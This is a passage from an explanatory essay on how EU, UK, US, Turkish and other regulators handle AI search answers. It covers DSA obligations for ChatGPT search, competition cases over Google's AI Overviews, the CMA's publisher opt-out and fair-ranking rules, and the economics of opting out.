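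In the United States, neither the vet nor a newspaper has a comparable right. In *Zhang v. Baidu*, the court treated the selection of search results as protected speech. A Florida law requires large services, including search engines, to explain removals to the users who posted the content. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court told the lower courts to examine whether requiring such explanations burdens the companies' expression too heavily. Even if the law survives, it concerns people's own posts on a service, so it has the same gap as Article 17.

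### Cost, delay and political pressure

Verfassungsblog cites two estimates of what compliance costs a single large platform: $150 million, from a research centre of the technology industry association CCIA, and €260 million a year, from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. ChatGPT's search had 159.1 million EU users when the Commission designated it, so the higher estimate comes to about €1.63 per user per year. OpenAI could bear the total cost, but it would ruin a small rival.

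Verfassungsblog notes that the market became more concentrated after the EU's data protection law took effect, and that small IT firms lost a larger share of their profits than large ones. The DSA is only loosely comparable, because its strictest duties apply only above 45 million users, while the data protection law applies to everyone. The threshold may even help smaller answer engines, at least until they approach it.

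Delay is the more serious objection. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search had about 120 million monthly users in the EU. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026), the Commission hoped to decide on the designation by the end of March 2026. It took until the end of August. If OpenAI misses the January deadline, no penalty follows automatically. The Commission has to open a case, which typically takes 18 to 24 months, so one opened in January 2027 would end between July 2028 and January 2029. Copilot's election filter changed a great deal within three months. An inquiry lasting 18 months or more would examine systems that no longer exist, although its result could still bind the next ones.

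Under the DSA, the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but whether it will fine an American one is partly a political question. Verfassungsblog reported in February 2026 that the United States was preparing a trade investigation into the EU's digital laws and had barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, and others from entering the country. The Commission both enforces the DSA against the largest services and negotiates on trade. Verfassungsblog calls this dual role the central weakness in the EU's position and suggests independent oversight.

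The Commission can also put pressure on OpenAI. Its list of risks includes elections and public security, and before a tense election it could press the company to do more about Russian propaganda. The easiest way for OpenAI to comply would be to drop doubtful sources, including lawful commentary like the *taz* article on sanctions. Balkin warned about this arrangement, in which a government presses one company over what others have written. The duty to consider freedom of expression is meant to prevent it. But a propaganda story in an answer is much easier for an official to notice than a missing commentary, so the duty will have little force unless OpenAI's auditors test for lawful pages that the engine has dropped.

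## Competition law and the publisher opt-out

The DSA doesn't let a newspaper decide whether Google may use its articles in an AI Overview. Competition authorities have taken up that question because, until June 2026, a publisher could stay out of Google's AI answers only by giving up something in ordinary search. Lawyers call this a tie, in which a company makes people who need its dominant product accept something else as well.

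### How the tie worked

Google fetches pages for ordinary search and for its AI answers with the same crawler, Googlebot, so a site that turned the crawler away disappeared from both. Site owners had finer controls, and Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* points out that its controls for previews also apply to AI Overviews. But before June 2026 none of them took a page out of the AI answers and left its ordinary listing intact:

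| Control | What it withholds | What it costs in ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| noindex | The page, from all of Google Search | The whole listing |
| nosnippet | The page's text, from AI answers and previews | The lines of text under the link |
| Google-Extended | Content, from Gemini's training and the Gemini app | Nothing, but AI Overviews can still use the page |
| Search generative AI setting (since June 2026) | The site, from AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover | Nothing, according to Google |

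A vet who used nosnippet on a post about sick dogs in 2025 would have kept the link in search results but lost the text telling searchers what the post was about. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026) describes the old choice as losing visibility in search or accepting Google's terms. This is a slight overstatement, since the link remained, but few publishers would have wanted a link without a snippet.

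The tie weakened publishers' bargaining position, because Google could use their content for free, though OpenAI sometimes pays for it. It also gave Google an advantage over other answer engines, which publishers could block without losing their place in Google's results.

### The American refusal

In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The Justice Department and a group of states then proposed remedies, including a way for publishers to keep their pages out of Google's AI products while staying in search. Mehta rejected the opt-out in September 2025 because the plaintiffs hadn't supported it with evidence from publishers.

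The decision doesn't establish that the tie is lawful, because Mehta was deciding how to remedy a monopoly that Google had maintained mainly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone, sued Google over AI Overviews the same month, and a publisher can use its own lawsuit to present the evidence that the government's case lacked.

### The British order

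Under a 2024 law, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in some activity and then set rules for it, without first proving that the company broke the law. It designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), issued on 3 June, is the first rule it has made under this power. It defines a publisher as anyone who puts content on the web, so it covers a vet's blog as well as the Guardian.

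Google must let publishers withhold their content from training, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and from grounding (using retrieved pages to write or check an answer). It may not rank a site lower for opting out. Google must also explain how it uses publishers' content, and take reasonable steps to credit sources accurately and give users a clear way to reach them. It doesn't have to remove what its models learned before a publisher opted out.

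The rule took effect on 3 December 2026, except that Google has until March 2027 to offer a control for individual pages. It protects publishers anywhere in the world, but only in answers shown to people in the UK. The CMA added a ban on retaliation because publishers feared Google might demote them in other countries for opting out in the UK.

Publishers had asked for much more. Some wanted Google to seek permission before using their pages. The CMA kept the opt-out, treating its rule as separate from copyright, which the government is still working on. Others wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because a publisher might feel unable to leave the first but be happy to leave the second. The CMA thought this could make the controls too complicated.

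The largest dispute was over whether to make Google run a separate crawler for AI. Supporters said this would make compliance easier to monitor and let sites block the AI crawler directly instead of trusting Google to honour a setting. Google called the idea an extreme structural remedy. The CMA rejected it on cost, noting that Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, so a second crawler on that scale would burden websites as well as Google. Without a separate crawler, outsiders can't easily see what Google does with a page after fetching it. The CMA will rely on reports from Google, every six months for the first year, and decided against requiring an independent audit at the start.

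Google complained that parts of the proposal would restrict it more than its close AI rivals. On publishers' right to opt out of AI while staying in search, that argument is weak, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity already let sites block their crawlers without losing visibility in Google's results. Publishers also wanted the CMA to stop Google from using opted-out material that it finds in open-source datasets, but the CMA allows this because anyone can use those datasets.

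The rule doesn't require Google to pay for content. In January, the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) said it would wait 12 months to see the effect of its first measures before deciding on fair terms for content. By June, Google had announced more AI features in search, and the CMA said it would bring its work on fair terms forward if needed.

### Turkey, the European Union, India and Brazil

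Turkey's Competition Board did address payment, in an interim order adopted on 8 October 2026 and announced on 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*). Under the order, Google must not discriminate among news publishers, its terms must reflect the economic value of their content, and their choice about AI must not affect their visibility elsewhere on Google. The announcement gives no deadline, technical method or formula for that value, so the order may change little until the Board specifies them. The order also covers only news publishers, so it does not protect other sites, such as a vet's.

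The Board has opened a full investigation into whether Google is abusing its dominant position through AI Overviews and AI Mode. In its preliminary inquiry, the Board examined lost traffic, unfair terms in Google's contracts with publishers, and unequal treatment in licensing. It also examined whether the features shut out rival AI chatbots.

The European Commission opened a similar investigation in December 2025 under the EU's ordinary competition rules. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' pages for AI answers without proper payment, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in Google Search. It is also looking at YouTube, which requires uploaders to let Google use their videos for AI but bars rival developers from training on them. In September 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire. The investigation has no fixed deadline and could end in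 binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide revenue.

Five French publishing and digital marketing associations added a complaint in October, three months after AI Overviews launched in France on 22 July. In a joint statement dated 29 October, they call themselves the largest coalition of French website publishers ever to go before the EU's competition authority, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). They say that Google uses their articles for answers that replace visits to their sites and gives them no effective control. They haven't published the complaint itself, and the statement contains no traffic figures, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is. The late launch should help them produce such figures, because French sites can compare their traffic before and after it.

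The Indian and Brazilian cases are older than AI Overviews. The Competition Commission of India ordered an investigation in January 2022, after an association of digital news publishers complained that Google gave them too small a share of advertising revenue and too little information about it. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened an inquiry in 2019 into Google's use of news content in its results. Both began as disputes over headlines and snippets, which gave readers a reason to click through to the publishers' sites. An AI answer can replace that visit, so the publishers' argument is now stronger.

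### Google's control as built

In February 2026 a senior Google executive told a London conference that letting publishers opt out of AI Overviews was a huge engineering challenge. On 3 June, the day of the CMA's decision, Google began testing an opt-out control with some British site owners. It had published a detailed help document by 25 June, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026). Herdl's *Search Generative AI Controls rolling out beyond the UK* reports that site owners in the United States and elsewhere have since seen the control in their settings. However, Herdl is a marketing agency, and Google has promised only to extend the control after testing.

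PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* describes the opt-out setting in Search Console, which includes every site by default. If the owner excludes a site, AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, stop linking to it and stop using its pages to write answers. The change takes a day or two, sometimes longer. The setting doesn't affect AI training, which the owner has to opt out of separately through Google-Extended.

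The rules PPC Land describes let owners set the control for one section of a site, although PPC Land says the control works only for whole domains. Owners can register a section as its own "property", which inherits the main site's setting unless they change it. A newspaper could therefore exclude its investigations and leave its recipes in, but it can't yet exclude a single article.

Google promises that the setting won't influence ranking outside the AI features, but warns in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that sites that opt out will get no traffic or impressions from those features. That warning matters more as Google moves ordinary features into AI answers. Southern (2026) reported in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* that Top Stories news carousels were appearing inside AI Overviews by July 2026. A newspaper that opts out may lose its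 place there. The CMA's rule stops Google from displaying opted-out content differently outside the AI features, but Google decides what goes inside them, so part of the old tie could return without Google breaching the rule.

Few publishers are known to have used the control. At a Press Gazette event on 30 June, speakers told publishers it would be a "travesty" if none of them did. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the Daily Mail and the review site Trusted Reviews were still waiting for click data in November. Google's first reports showed how often a page appeared in AI answers but not how often people clicked on it. The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to supply clicks and click-through rates too, though Google may combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Before opting out, a publisher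 would want to know how many of its clicks come from the AI features, but so far it has only another site's estimate of 21%.

### Deals that rule out the opt-out

Some publishers may give up the option to opt out of AI Overviews by contract. Google has begun pilot deals that pay publishers for AI uses of their content, and it reportedly threatened to exclude those that opt out from these deals (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*).

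Google has a reasonable defence for withholding payment from publishers that opt out if the payment is for use in AI answers, since nobody pays for material they can't use. It would be harder to defend if the payment were for something else, such as use in the Gemini app, and Google also required publishers to stay in AI Overviews. Google would then be tying publishers to AI Overviews through money instead of search visibility. One of the legal grounds for the British rule is a power to stop Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its AI services alongside search, and a conditional payment looks a lot like an incentive. But the CMA also wants publishers to negotiate deals with Google, and its example of a forbidden penalty is a lower ranking, so it's unclear whether withholding a deal would count.

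The publishers who can get such deals are mostly large. They have the most valuable content to withdraw, so if the deals keep them in, the publishers that opt out will mainly be ones whose absence would hardly affect Google.

### Rules on ranking

A second British rule covers how Google ranks its results. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, issued on 17 June 2026, requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including within AI answers. Google may not consider whether a publisher buys advertising, has a commercial deal with Google, has opted out of AI or has exercised its legal rights. It must apply the same criteria to its own services as to competing ones. Google has until 17 December to comply, according to the CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026).

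Google can depart for up to six months from its duty to treat its own services and other companies' services alike when it introduces a new search feature. The exemption lifts no other duty, so Google can't use it to punish publishers for opting out. It is therefore narrower than suggested by the Professional Publishers Association, which represents magazines and said in Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent* that the exemption gives Google too much room.

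In the consultation, several publishers also asked for a right to an independent appeal against demotions whenever a complaint stayed unresolved or a publisher suffered serious financial harm, and some wanted it to cover decisions by algorithms. Google replied that it already had complaints channels and that logging every objection to a ranking change would be unworkable. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) grants independent dispute settlement only to publishers that Google has manually removed from its index. Publishers that have received another manual penalty can ask Google to reconsider and should get an answer within 14 business days.

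Most falls in ranking come from algorithms, so neither procedure covers them. Google must give 30 business days' notice of a change to its ranking system that publishers can act on, and 15 business days' notice of any other significant change that it can explain. If a change halves the vet's visitors, the vet can send Google feedback. If at least 50 publishers do so within 30 business days, Google has to pass the feedback to the CMA, which may discuss the effects with Google but won't question the purpose of the change. Feedback only about one publisher's position relative to another's doesn't count.

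Titles owned by the same company count separately towards the 50. A newspaper group with 50 local titles could therefore reach the threshold alone, though 50 vets who don't know each other probably couldn't reach it.

There is a good argument for keeping the procedure narrow. Whenever one site rises in a ranking, another falls, so every change produces complaints, and a tribunal that heard them all would end up deciding the rankings. But the sites most likely to lose unfairly are small ones that nobody at Google has looked at, and the rule helps them least.

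### Whether the Digital Markets Act reaches AI answers

The EU has had rules on ranking for longer, in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law for the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers". The Act has covered Google Search since the Commission designated it in 2023. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers to rank their own services above similar ones from other companies. Article 6(12) requires them to offer fair and non-discriminatory terms of access to their search engines and a way to settle disputes, so Google already had an EU procedure it could offer Britain.

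The act's definition of ranking includes the relevance that a search engine gives to results, whatever technology presents them and even if the engine shows only one. Under that definition, choosing eight pages for an AI Overview is ranking.

It is less clear whether Google breaks the rule by placing an overview above everyone else's links. If the overview is a separate service, Google is putting its own product first, which Article 6(5) forbids. If it is only a new way of showing search results, there is no second service to favour. Google told the CMA that search is an integrated product, not a collection of separable features, and would presumably tell the Commission the same. The Commission's reasoning on ChatGPT, that a written answer can be a search result "in any format", gives that argument some support. But the same reasoning would make it harder for Google to deny that fair conditions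 of access apply to the overview's sources.

The Commission hasn't relied on the DMA for its main AI case, perhaps because it sees the ordinary competition rules as a stronger legal basis. It did use the DMA in November 2025 to investigate whether Google unfairly demotes news publishers under a spam policy aimed at sites that host other companies' commercial pages. The CMA plans to discuss the same policy with Google. ChatGPT's status under the DSA doesn't make it a gatekeeper under the DMA, which requires a separate designation.

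### What a publisher gains by leaving

When a publisher opts out, the overview can still appear without its content. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the first ordinary result gained about 11 clicks per hundred searches, but only because an extension hid the whole overview. Google warns in its documentation that after a site opts out, the AI features may show similar content from other sites.

The costs and gains can be put side by side. Citations in an overview receive about three clicks per hundred searches, and an overview cites about eight pages, so an average cited page gives up roughly 0.4 clicks by leaving. If q is the probability that its departure makes the overview disappear, a page in first place gains on average when

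11 × q > 0.4, or when q is above about 4%.

Few pages are so hard to replace that Google would show no overview without them. Even if a page in sixth place were one of them, it would gain almost nothing by opting out, because hardly anyone clicks that far down. These figures are averages from desktop users, and they leave out losses such as a place in Top Stories. Counting those losses would raise the threshold.

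Publishers could still use the opt-out as a threat in negotiations, and the CMA expects it to improve their bargaining position. The strength of the threat depends on how much the publisher's content adds to Google's answers, which is b from the earlier inequality, summed over many answers. For the vet, b is close to zero, so Google can easily drop the vet's page and the vet can't make Google pay for it. A national newspaper with exclusive reporting has more bargaining power, and many publishers opting out together would have even more, although this would give the engine poorer sources. An agreement among competing publishers to opt out together could break competition law.

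Some respondents to the CMA doubted that a right to refuse would be enough. They pointed to the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which let publishers refuse the use of their content or demand a fee, and argued that Google's bargaining power had undermined it. Unlike the directive, the British rule forbids Google to lower a publisher's ranking for refusing, so publishers risk less by using it. The CMA has postponed the question of whether the rule will get them paid.

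### No right to be included

All these orders deal with publishers whose content Google uses against their will. The vet, by contrast, wants the warning about the weedkiller to appear. No competition authority has ordered Google to include anyone's page in an answer.

The British ranking rule comes closest, because it covers the unpaid results within AI answers. The rule would apply if Google left out the vet's post because the vet had once sued it, or if Google favoured its own pet-care service. But a filter that drops every unproven allegation about a named product treats all publishers alike, so Google could defend it as objective and non-discriminatory. The feedback procedure would also exclude the vet's complaint, because it concerns one publisher's position. A Turkish newspaper might do better under the ban on discrimination among news publishers, if it could show that Google used competitors'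 reports but consistently left out the newspaper's.

Readers get even less, because the British rule on crediting sources covers only the pages that an answer uses. A reader in Britain who asks about a scandal that one newspaper uncovered may get an overview written from other sites, with no sign that the newspaper has opted out. This will happen more often as more publishers use their new right. Google has to tell the CMA how many publishers use each control, and the CMA expects it to publish a summary, but totals won't help a reader judge a particular answer.

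Google could add a note under an overview, as it does under ordinary results when it has removed a link for copyright reasons. The note would have to name the sites that rank near the top for that search but have opted out of the overview. A general statement that some sites have opted out would soon appear everywhere and would not inform readers, like Bing's permanent notice about privacy removals. Google already has the information it needs to name the sites, and doing so would also send them some of the readers they lost.
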